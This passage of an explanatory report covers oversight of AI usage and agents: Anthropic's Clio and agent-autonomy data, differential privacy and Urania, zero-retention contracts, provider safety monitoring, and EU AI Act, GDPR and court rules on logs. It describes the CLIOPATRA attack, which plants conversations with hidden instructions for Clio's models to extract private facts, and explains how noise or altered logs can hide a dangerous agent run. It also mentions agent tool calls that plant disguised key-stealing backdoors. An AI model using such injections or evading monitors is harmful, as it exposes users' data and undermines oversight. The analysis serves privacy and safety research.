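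Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. The pattern was not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic was able to ban the accounts only because it still had records linking them to the conversations Clio had grouped together.

### A million tool calls by agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to agents. It uses 998,481 tool calls by customers of Anthropic's public API, along with samples of 500,000 sessions, 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions from Claude Code.

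Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each API call from 1 to 10, and the software grouped similar calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

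In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

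An operator could learn the turn lengths, approvals and interruptions from metadata alone, but rating risk and finding out why agents stopped required reading content. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped by itself, it was asking for missing credentials or access. A user who answers by pasting in a key puts a secret into the transcript, so a security team can use this aggregate figure to see where to offer a safer way to supply keys.

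The group summaries are less useful for investigating alarming behavior. One of the riskiest groups consisted of attempts to add backdoors, disguised as ordinary features, that steal API keys. Anthropic believes that many such tool calls came from security evaluations but has no way to tell. It also can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it sees the calls one at a time.

The software excludes groups with too few calls or customers, so rare uses don't appear. The July attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below any minimum number of customers, because all of the roughly 700 agents belonged to one organisation.

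### Mistakes that nobody can look up

In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the groups and their sizes. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

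Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains one way this happens. If a question asks for a flaw in every conversation, Claude will name one even when there is none, and the resulting groups will make problems look more common than they are. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected a wording error.

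The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset whose conversations they could read. Some worked well there but not on conversations with Claude, whose users have different habits. A company could prepare a similar test set from invented agent sessions, or from sessions whose users consented, but the set would have to resemble the company's real work.

### Differential privacy

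Minimum group sizes don't mathematically guarantee privacy. If the minimum is 50 conversations, one person's conversation can bring a group from 49 to 50 and cause Clio to publish a description of it.

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much one record can affect what a reader sees. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A method *M* of publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

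Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, *e*^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the record as without it. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise.

Suppose a company wants to know how many agent sessions open a credential file each day. The runtime recognises such files while it still has the path, and sends the collector only a flag. The collector counts at most one session per user, so one person can change the total by at most 1. It then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the largest change one person can cause, divided by ε, and the standard deviation is √2 times the scale:

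scale = 1 / 0.5 = 2

standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8

On 95% of days, the published number is within 6 of the true one. If a new version of the agent raises the count from 400 to 480, the change is obvious.

If the company counts up to five sessions per user, one person can change the total by 5. The noise scale rises to 10 and its standard deviation to 14.1, so the published number can easily be off by 20 or 30. A limit of one session reduces the noise but hides heavy use, so a hijacked agent that opens credential files in 300 sessions under one account adds only 1 to the count.

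### Why the noise hides a single dangerous run

Now suppose that agents in a small team should never open a credential file, and that the company sets an alert for any published count of 1 or more. On a day without any such session, the noise alone reaches 1 with a probability of

½ × *e*^(−1/2) ≈ 30%

On a day with one such session, the alert fires 50% of the time, so it misses half of the dangerous days. It also fires on nearly a third of the harmless ones. The alert is therefore 1.65 times as likely to fire on a dangerous day as on a harmless one, which is exactly the limit in the definition. No other way of publishing the count at ε = 0.5 could achieve a higher ratio, because a number that reliably revealed the dangerous session would also reveal that person's session to every reader.

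Repeated publication weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. For someone who uses the agent every day, 30 daily counts at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 15, and *e*¹⁵ is about 3.3 million. To keep the month's total at 0.5, the company would need ε = 1/60 each day, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 85. It could instead publish one monthly count with the original noise, but then a rise on the 2nd would not show until the end of the month.

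The collector has the true count before it adds the noise, so the privacy guarantee limits only what people can learn from the published number. The company could have the collector separately notify a security officer about each flagged session. That would catch the dangerous run, but the notifications would not be differentially private.

### Urania's guarantee and its cost

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy difficult to apply to Clio because Clio's output is free text. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the summaries.

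Urania, developed at Google Research, also turns conversations into embeddings and groups them, but its clustering method adds noise to the centres. It then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups below a threshold. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a summary from the most frequent keywords alone. The five-keyword limit restricts how much one conversation can change the counts, just as the limit on sessions per user restricts each user's effect on the daily count. The privacy guarantee comes from the noise and the limits, so it holds even if a model ignores its instructions.

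Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total ε in the table is the sum of the values for clustering, keyword counts, group sizes and the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 17 | 72.3% |
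| Low privacy | 8 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect the clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but could not determine which. An overseer looking for unfamiliar behaviour would probably lose the uncommon topics that matter most, since they have the fewest conversations to outweigh the noise.

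Even the strongest setting allows a result to be up to *e*⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely with a conversation as without it. The actual leakage may be far smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee is much weaker than the daily count's, where the limit is 1.65 times. Urania also protects single conversations rather than people, so for someone with 20 conversations in the data, the ε for all of them together is up to 20 times as high.

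A language model comparing individual summaries chose Urania's over the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues think the keyword limits may make the summaries more focused. But both systems' summaries scored poorly in a separate rating, averaging below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes applying it to requests to generate or edit images with Nano Banana, Google's image model. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer method and compares it with five baselines, including Urania. The paper leaves out most other systems because they cannot guarantee differential privacy throughout.

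### Extracting private facts from Clio's summaries

Minimum group sizes protect people only if the members of a group are independent. Someone who supplies most of a group's conversations can learn a lot about the rest. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio. The researchers planted conversations that resembled a target's and contained hidden instructions for Clio's models, then tried to learn the target's disease from the published summaries. The targets were 100 invented medical conversations among 1,000 real ones from WildChat.

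An attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could guess the disease 22% of the time without seeing any summaries. With the summaries, the success rate rose to 39% when Clio ran on Claude models and 81% when it ran on Qwen models. These figures include lucky guesses. An attacker who answered only when a summary named a disease gave answers for 17% of targets with Claude and 65% with Qwen, and at least 98% of those answers were right. Annamalai and colleagues also adapted the attack to coding requests that mention a company's name, which are closer to what a coding agent receives.

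The attack becomes much less effective as the dataset grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed the disease of 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few disclosures are a serious breach if they are certain.

The tested copy of Clio was easier to attack than the original in some ways. The main tests left out the final privacy check, although a separate test found that such checks miss major leaks. The copy's published algorithm also requires only a minimum number of conversations. Clio requires a minimum number of accounts as well, so a real attacker would need many accounts.

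Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but considers the attack impractical. It says that an attacker would not know the sampling period or the researchers' questions in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume, form a group above the minimum sizes, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic also gave the results of its three outside studies to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks and could not identify any user.

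Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who knows a study's design, such as an outside researcher or someone who knows one. They also cite claims that malicious actors already send Claude millions of automated conversations. Both sides agree that the attack is possible but disagree about how much effort it would take. The effort would matter less with differential privacy, because its limit holds for every dataset, including one an attacker has filled with planted conversations. But the limit would be of little use at an ε as high as 17.

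Aggregates can reveal facts about individuals without any attack. In Anthropic's example, a group of 100 conversations shows low frustration in 70% and medium frustration in 29%. The remaining conversation must have shown high frustration, even though the software suppressed that count. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. The Imperial College team also linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will hide even more rare uses.

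### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

All of these methods require somebody to hold the text long enough to analyse it. Under a zero-data-retention contract, a model provider promises not to store a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but cannot reread an earlier request if a later one makes it look suspicious. Tamkin and colleagues excluded customers with such contracts from Clio's analysis.

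By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. They can include prompts, replies and the outputs of safety classifiers. Customers can apply for zero retention, but it excludes some services. As of November 2026, these include OpenAI's agents endpoint, which stores the data an agent needs for its task until the customer deletes it. Third-party MCP servers that an agent calls follow their own retention rules. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, regardless of the customer's contract.

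OpenAI still offers zero retention for its strongest models, even GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. The option is available to eligible API customers on supported endpoints.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, on every platform that offers them. Automated systems review the stored text by default. Older Claude models remain available with zero retention. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

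The companies' positions have since moved closer. Anthropic temporarily allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that people may read only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff review it.

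### Safety monitoring in the customer's own storage

Both companies are introducing software that reads stored conversations their staff can't normally see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the customer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only its category and severity. With 16 categories and four severity levels, for example, each alert would give OpenAI at most 6 bits of information.

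*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a similar arrangement, which Anthropic is introducing in phases from autumn 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can decide independently whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys and whether to allow only automated review.

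| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5 to 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal retention of API content | up to 30 days | at least 30 days |
| Zero retention | eligible API customers, with approval | eligible customers' internal applications, for a limited time |
| Monitoring across requests without provider-held text | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |

Unlike Clio, these systems report on individual customers, so a minimum group size cannot hide a single dangerous run. But OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check an alert that may be false, so they have to decide whether to restrict the customer using only a category and a severity level. The customer can read the text and share it in an appeal. An honest customer has good reason to share it, but a customer who is misusing the model does not, and might also try to delete or alter the conversations it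 stores. The provider would need an independent count of requests to notice that some conversations are missing.

Attacks spread over several customers may also be harder to detect, because each customer holds only part of the evidence. The provider could compare alerts across customers, but only if the activity at each one was suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

A contract with the model provider also doesn't change what the customer's own agent runtime records. A company could use Astra with zero retention and still keep the web shop's database password for years in the tool arguments that Codex sends to the company's telemetry collector.

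## Legal duties to log, to minimise and to preserve

A company in the European Union may be breaking data-protection law if it keeps a database password in its telemetry for years. But from December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep records of what certain agents do. Courts can also order a company to keep records it would otherwise have deleted.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor its operation. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and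 a deployer uses it professionally.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Each party must keep only the logs under its control. If a vendor's agent sends telemetry only to the customer's own collector, the customer has to keep it and the vendor may have nothing to keep. Article 21 lets an authority demand access to a provider's logs if it gives reasons.

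These articles specify log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The matched input is content, so an operator of another kind of system could argue that lawmakers named content where they wanted it logged. A regulator could reply that other systems must record whatever the three purposes need. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, links the purpose of spotting risks to identifying the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, which requires more than a record of their lengths.

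### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, not on how independently it works. The National Law Review summarises the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I concerns AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk even if it makes only one database query per applicant, while a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands by itself usually would not be. The web-shop agent falls outside the list, as does a personal assistant such as OpenClaw in ordinary use.

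The list leaves the boundaries unclear. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. A company that uses a general assistant to screen applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to build in the logging itself. The European Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

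The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Its logging articles therefore probably would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of which ran on an internal research model.

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Until then, a company cannot justify keeping an agent's logs by citing a duty under Article 12, but the limits on keeping personal data have applied since 2018.

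### What the logging standards add

Two draft standards give more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical specification, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act.

*Artificial intelligence* (2025), ISO/IEC's draft international standard, acknowledges that nobody can fully know what is important to log until a system is running. It lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and human interventions. According to VDE, the draft prescribes no fixed schema but requires details of errors and how the system handled them, along with context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

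Most of the details that VDE says logs must capture fit in a content-free record, but error messages do not. OpenClaw leaked Telegram tokens through error text, so an operator would have good reason to keep the error code and drop the message. It is unclear whether the final standard will allow this, because VDE's summary describes the 2025 draft.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 by whether the logs give "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

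A runtime can show the version with one bounded field, but the intended purpose is harder to show. If an agent ranks job applicants, its tool names, durations and outcomes could be identical whether it ranked them by experience or by age.

CEN also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. This suits coarse records well, because a runtime can record that a required approval never arrived without storing the action the approval was for.

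The draft may also require some companies to keep logs for longer than six months. If a system could cause irreversible harm, companies must keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A rejected applicant may learn that a screening system was biased only years later, when a log kept for six months would already have been deleted.

Neither standard was final in mid-2026. Smith reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and that the European one was at the public enquiry stage. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both as under development in July. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, had planned to make the Act's standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The entry for the European logging draft now lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before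 the first logging duties begin.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. The standard must be cited before following it creates a presumption that a company complies. A standard on quality management, which is separate from the logging standard, took effect in this way on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

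### What the GDPR lets a company keep

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any agent that handles personal data for a company, whether or not the AI Act classes the agent as high-risk. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person.

| GDPR article | Rule | Consequence for telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(c), data minimisation | personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs | every field needs a stated purpose |
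| 5(1)(e), storage limitation | no identifiable data for longer than the purpose needs | different fields may need different deletion dates |
| 25, data protection by design and by default | build the limits into the system, and by default process only what each purpose needs | content capture stays off unless a specific purpose needs it |
| 32, security | protection that suits the risk, such as pseudonymisation and encryption | restricted access, and no working credentials in readable logs |

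The word "adequate" also matters to overseers, because a record that is too thin for its purpose breaks the minimisation rule. If a company says it keeps telemetry to investigate attacks, but nobody could investigate an attack with it, the company has little justification for keeping the personal data in it.

A record can still fall under the GDPR after its text is removed. Claude Code's default events can include the developer's e-mail address, and even a random identifier is personal data for a company that can link it to an employee. The database password is not personal data in itself, but copying it into a widely readable log weakens the security that Article 32 requires for the customers' orders.

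The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs. In its 2020 guidelines on data protection by design, the European Data Protection Board advised companies to decide which personal data their logs need and for how long. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 keeping logs for six months to a year in most cases, and up to three years in some justified cases. Six months is also the AI Act's minimum.

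However, the CNIL was writing about logs that record who did what to which data and when. Its advice is good support for keeping a content-free agent record for six months, but weak support for keeping prompts and command output that long.

### The web-shop repair in two stores

A company could try to satisfy both laws by splitting the record in two. Suppose the web-shop agent counted as high-risk and repaired the shop on 1 March.

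| | Content-free record | Encrypted content |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for the command | shell tool, database client, success, 1–5 s, 1–10 kB | full command and output, including the password |
| Deleted | 1 September | 8 March, unless an incident suspends deletion |
| Readers | security and operations staff | two incident officers acting together |
| Purpose | monitoring and traceability | investigating a specific incident |

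The runtime encrypts each day's content with a new key. It encrypts that key with a public key, whose matching private key the two officers hold jointly, and deletes its own unencrypted copy at the end of the day. From then on, an agent with shell access can't use the runtime to read the earlier text. After seven days, the company destroys the encrypted key, which makes every copy of the text unreadable, including backups, as long as no backup contains the key.

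If an alert fires on 5 March, the officers suspend deletion for the affected sessions and record who opened the text and why. They also need to set an end date for the suspension, or the data from each incident will be kept permanently.

The short limit greatly reduces how much text the company holds. With 412 shell calls a day, a seven-day store contains the text of 2,884 calls. Keeping content from 1 March to 1 September would mean storing

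412 × 184 = 75,808 calls

or about 26 times as many.

### Whether two stores satisfy both laws

The AI Act and the GDPR do not directly contradict each other. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping certain logs, while the GDPR requires a company to show that it needs the personal data it keeps. A legal duty to log is a recognised ground for keeping personal data, and the AI Act makes its minimum subject to other laws, "in particular" those on personal data. But the duty justifies keeping only the data needed for the three logging purposes, so it does not give a company general permission to store whole conversations.

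Supporters of the two-store design can argue that Article 12 concerns relevant events, and that the content-free record keeps them for the full six months. The stored text is kept for a separate purpose, security, which the GDPR recognises as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary. Encryption, restricted access and early deletion are the kinds of measures its Articles 25 and 32 call for.

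A regulator could object that the encrypted text is also an automatically generated log. If so, Article 19 might require the company to keep it for six months too, and deleting it on 8 March would be a breach. The company could answer that Article 12 covers only events relevant to the three purposes it lists, and that a complete copy of every command goes beyond them. This reading is reasonable, but neither article settles the point. A company that relies on this reading should document which store is its Article 12 log and why.

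The content-free record may also contain too little information. Without a field that distinguishes reading from writing, for example, it might not show whether the web-shop agent stayed within its intended purpose, as CEN's test requires.

Job screening is harder because Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. A company could not explain a rejection from tool names and durations. It could record, as bounded fields, the criteria the agent applied, the score, and whether a person overruled it. But this works only if the recorded criteria actually determined the score, and checking that may require the job application itself.

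*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and a lack of real oversight. Storing more text would not necessarily fix this. A runtime could record who was responsible for a decision, whether they opened the evidence and how long they took to approve it, without copying the evidence. These fields would reveal a good deal about employees, so they need their own justification under the GDPR.

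Seven days may also be too short, as it would have been for the July attack on Hugging Face. A company could keep the text for 30 days instead, but then an intruder with the officers' keys could read about four times as much of it.

Privacy advocates could object to keeping sessions for even seven days, because nearly all of them would be harmless and some would contain details of customers who never dealt with the agent. If the runtime could score each session and then discard the text, the company would have to explain why it needs to keep the text. Its best evidence would be a record of how often the officers opened the store and what they learned that they could not have learned otherwise. If they never opened it in a year, the company would have a weak case that keeping the text is necessary.

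On balance, the two-store design is defensible for an agent that repairs software, provided the content-free record separates consequential actions from harmless ones. An agent that makes decisions about people probably also needs a longer-lasting record of the reasons for each decision.

### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a company's deletion rules. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of whether it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

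OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order overrode its users' choices, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu products or API customers with zero-retention contracts. The general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

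An order like this would defeat the seven-day limit in the web-shop example. It was in force for 136 days, so a store that held a week of text at the start would have held

7 + 136 = 143 days

of text by the end, about 20 times as much. The database password would have stayed in it throughout. Encryption would not have changed this. It protects the store against intruders, but a court can order the company to use its keys.

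In November 2025, Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations relevant to the case, arguing that more than 99.99% were unrelated to it. Judge Wang rejected this, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Both considered the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access to be sufficient protection, although a conversation can identify its author without containing a name.

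The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it came from conversations OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business, not from those that only the preservation order had saved. Anything a company chooses to store can therefore become evidence in a dispute it did not foresee, even without a preservation order.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A US court can still penalise a company within its jurisdiction for refusing to comply, so a company operating in both places could face conflicting duties.

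It is safest to limit a record before any dispute arises, because once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit in the United States, it generally has to preserve relevant evidence and can be penalised for deleting it. A court could also demand a record without content, but a list of durations and sizes would not have let the publishers find copied articles or let OpenAI show that copying was rare.
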